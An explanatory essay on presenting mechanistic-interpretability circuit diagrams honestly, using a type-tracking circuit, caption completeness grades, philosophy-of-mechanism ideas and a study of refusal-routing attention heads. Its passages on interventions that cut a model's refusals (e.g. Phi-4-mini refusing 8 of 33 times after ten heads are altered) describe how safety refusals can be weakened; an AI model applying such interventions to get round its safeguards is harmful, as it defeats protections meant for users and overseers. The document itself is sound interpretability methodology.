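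The circuit has two attention heads. Head 73 in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` into the token `set()` or `""`, which then holds both a name and a type. When `current` appears again, head 26 in layer 6 uses the name as its query to find the earlier token, whose key contains the same name. It then copies the type to the last position. The induction heads in the "Mr Dursley" example work in much the same way.

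The next choice is the node type, and each head's query, key and value make better nodes than individual channels because Gao and colleagues' written description explains the circuit at that level. The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels. By their count, a query-key channel usually takes up two nodes, so the seven channels would give about 11 nodes, plus the reads from and writes to the residual stream. Drawing all 11 would imply that someone knows what each one does, but the description identifies only one channel by number, value channel 8 of head 73.

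Placing the nodes by layer and position gives a grid:

| | First `current` | `set()` or `""` | Last `current` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Name | Type | Name |
| Layer 4, head 73 | Value: name | Receives the name | |
| Layer 6, head 26 | | Key: name; value: type | Query: name; receives the type |
| Output | | | `.add` or `+=` |

The evidence is similar for most nodes and edges. The pruning algorithm kept the nodes, and the researchers worked out their roles by inspecting the pruned circuit. They also checked their descriptions with activation patching, but they don't report the results node by node. In the table, "inspection" refers to this combination of evidence.

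| Node or edge | Stage | Evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node: `set()` or `""` | Detection | The paired prompts differ only here | How the model encodes the type |
| Node: value of head 73 | Routing | Inspection | What else it carries in ordinary code |
| Node: key of head 26 | Routing | Inspection | Whether the name alone produces the match |
| Node: query of head 26 | Routing | Inspection | Whether it changes with the variable's name |
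| Node: value of head 26 | Routing | Inspection | Whether it carries anything besides the type |
| Edge: first `current` to value of head 73 | Routing | Inspection | Which name the head copies if two are nearby |
| Edge: head 73 to key of head 26 | Routing | Inspection | How much the match weakens without it |
| Edge: last `current` to query of head 26 | Routing | Inspection | Whether a constant query would do as well |
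| Edge: type token to value of head 26 | Routing | Inspection; the type must come from this token | Whether other parts also carry the type forward |
| Edge: head 26 to the logits | Output mapping | Inspection | Whether later layers contribute |

The query is the least supported part of the diagram. Every prompt ends in `current`, so the query would look the same on this task whether it depended on the name or was constant, as it is in the string-closing circuit. The test that Gao and colleagues used on the string-closing query would be informative here too. A more direct test would use a program with two variables, one a set and the other a string. The model's answer should change with the variable at the end of the prompt if head 26 matches names, and stay the same if the head only attends to the most recent type. Pruning kept the channels that carry the name, which is some evidence for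 name matching.

Filling in the stages shows that the circuit is mostly routing. The only detection in the drawing is the difference between two input tokens, and no neuron acts as a "set detector".

The last step is to list what the drawing leaves out. The seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues don't say how many of these belong to the circuit. Like the string-closing figure, the drawing also omits the embedding, the unembedding and the dense table of logit adjustments.

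### Captions that grade completeness

Gao and colleagues' captions already tell readers how complete each figure is, and the wording in the main text matches.

| Circuit | Caption | Confidence in the mechanism | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | "We omit no detail" | "confident" | 41 |
| Counting brackets | "simplified illustration" | "reasonably confident" | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out |
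| Tracking a type | "rough schematic" | "we believe" | 100 |

The researchers' confidence in a circuit doesn't simply follow its number of edges. The type-tracking circuit has far fewer edges than the bracket-counting one, but they introduce it as an example of a circuit that does not separate cleanly into a few interpretable activations. A small drawing can therefore deserve a lower grade than a large one.

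The grades are easier to interpret side by side than alone. "Rough schematic" has no fixed meaning, and even the figure described as omitting no detail leaves out irrelevant layers, according to the same caption. Reporting how much an omission raises the loss would be more precise. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, Gao and colleagues left out the last MLP layer. Setting the output they were studying to zero raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000269 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear stand-in raised the loss by only 0.000058. With those two numbers in the caption, readers could see that the omitted layer does something and that most of its contribution is simple.

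### Tying each claim to a measurement

A caption has room for only one overall grade, but the arrows in a figure often rest on different kinds of evidence. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank deals with this in an appendix table that matches each measurement to the claim it can support. In simplified form:

| Question | Measurement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts write towards refusal? | Direct logit attribution | A description of which parts carry the signal |
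| Which direction inside a head matters? | Altering the head's activation along that direction | A causal effect of that direction |
| Which activation can start the routing? | Swapping a head's activation between paired prompts | A candidate trigger |
| Does the gate affect later heads? | Setting the gate's output to zero | Dependence of those heads on the gate |
| Does an intervention change the response? | Generated answers with human labels | A change in behaviour |

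A reader can use this table to check how well an arrow is supported. An arrow from the gate to an amplifier head requires the fourth measurement. An arrow from the amplifiers to a box marked "refusal" requires the fifth, because direct attribution only describes what the heads write.

A second table in the appendix lists each major claim with the models tested, the sample size and the type of evidence. It includes a failed intervention on groups of heads in Gemma-2-2B, which reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. The table of knockout results also keeps two Gemma heads that come before the gate and so can't depend on it. Frank marks them as such and leaves them out of the count. Keeping these rows lets readers see the comparisons that didn't support the diagram.

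### Sketches and filler words

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as parts and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. A complete description has no gaps between start and finish, and there is a gap wherever nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for.

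They call a description with such gaps a sketch. A schema also leaves out detail, but a researcher can supply it when asked. The two can look identical on the page. A drawing of the string-closing circuit with only two boxes would be a schema, because Gao and colleagues have published the neurons and weights inside each box. The type-tracking drawing is a sketch because some of its details are still missing.

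In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver warns that filler terms such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" or "represent" can hide gaps in a model, because they name an activity without saying what it consists of. A black box or a question mark shows the reader that something is missing. Craver doesn't object to filler terms that researchers acknowledge as placeholders or can replace with a known mechanism. But when people forget that a term was provisional, they are left with "only an illusion of understanding".

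Two early diagrams of protein synthesis show why it helps to mark gaps, since a diagram without gaps can be further from the truth than one with an obvious gap. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew the energy supply and the site where proteins form, but no step that would put the amino acids in order. According to Machamer and colleagues, Zamecnik recalled in 1999 that he had known since the 1940s that DNA must play some role, yet his diagram has no mark for it. James Watson's 1954 diagram did include an ordering step, in which amino acids fitted into holes of different shapes along a strand of RNA. This was plausible but wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA was found, turned out to be very similar across species, so it was unlikely to have the right holes for so many different proteins.

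"Detects", "routes" and "gate" can be filler terms in a circuit diagram. A simple check is to replace the word with the steps it stands for. In the string-closing circuit, "detects the quotation mark" stands for two residual channels, two neurons and the weights between them. In the type-tracking circuit, "routes the type" stands for matching two copies of a name and then copying the type, although the evidence for the match is incomplete. The MLP pathway in Frank's figure can't yet be replaced with any steps, so it should have a question mark.

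"Gate" is harder to judge. When neuroscientists say that a sodium channel gates the flow of sodium into a nerve cell, they can describe the mechanism. A change in voltage repels a positively charged part of the channel, that part turns, and a pore opens that sodium ions move through. For head 17.17 in Qwen3-8B, Frank can say where the head attends and which later heads weaken without it, but the experiments don't show whether those heads read its output through their queries, keys or values.

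The word also leads readers to expect that closing the gate would stop the refusals. Frank tested this on Phi-4-mini, with 33 human-labelled answers per condition. The unmodified model refused every time. It still refused 32 times after an intervention on its gate candidate alone, but only 8 times after an intervention on ten heads spread over several layers. With so few answers, the single head's effect on the refusal rate could be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 8. Frank's definition allows for this result, since a gate need not determine the response by itself, but a reader who sees only the word "gate" in a diagram won't know that.

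### Figure, caption and appendix

Printing all the evidence on a diagram can make the mechanism hard to see. The type-tracking drawing, for example, has only five arrows, but its evidence table needs ten rows. Craver makes a similar point about ideally complete descriptions, which would be too detailed for people to use or learn much from.

People often copy figures into slides and summaries without their captions, so the figure itself should include whatever readers need to avoid misreading it. It should show each node with its layer and position, use a different line style for each kind of evidence, and put a question mark at each known gap. Scores and sample sizes can go outside the figure.

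The caption should state the behaviour, the prompts and what an arrow means. It should also grade the drawing's completeness, name the largest omission and define any word that could be a filler term. A caption for the type-tracking circuit might read:

> This rough schematic shows how a weight-sparse model chooses between `.add` and `+=` after the variable name `current`. Dashed arrows mark connections whose roles Gao and colleagues inferred by inspecting a pruned circuit. The prompts always use the same name, so they cannot show whether the query depends on it (marked "?"). The drawing omits most of the 100 edges between these channels and the rest of the network.

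The row-by-row evidence, the failed tests and the effect of each omission belong in the appendix. Listing all of this works for a circuit with a dozen nodes, but the larger of the two feature circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand has 223. For a circuit that large, the appendix could have one row for each group of features, with the individual nodes in a data file. Gao and colleagues do something similar by releasing their models' weights, the pruned circuits and the code for viewing them, so a reader who doubts an arrow in the rough schematic can inspect the connections behind it.
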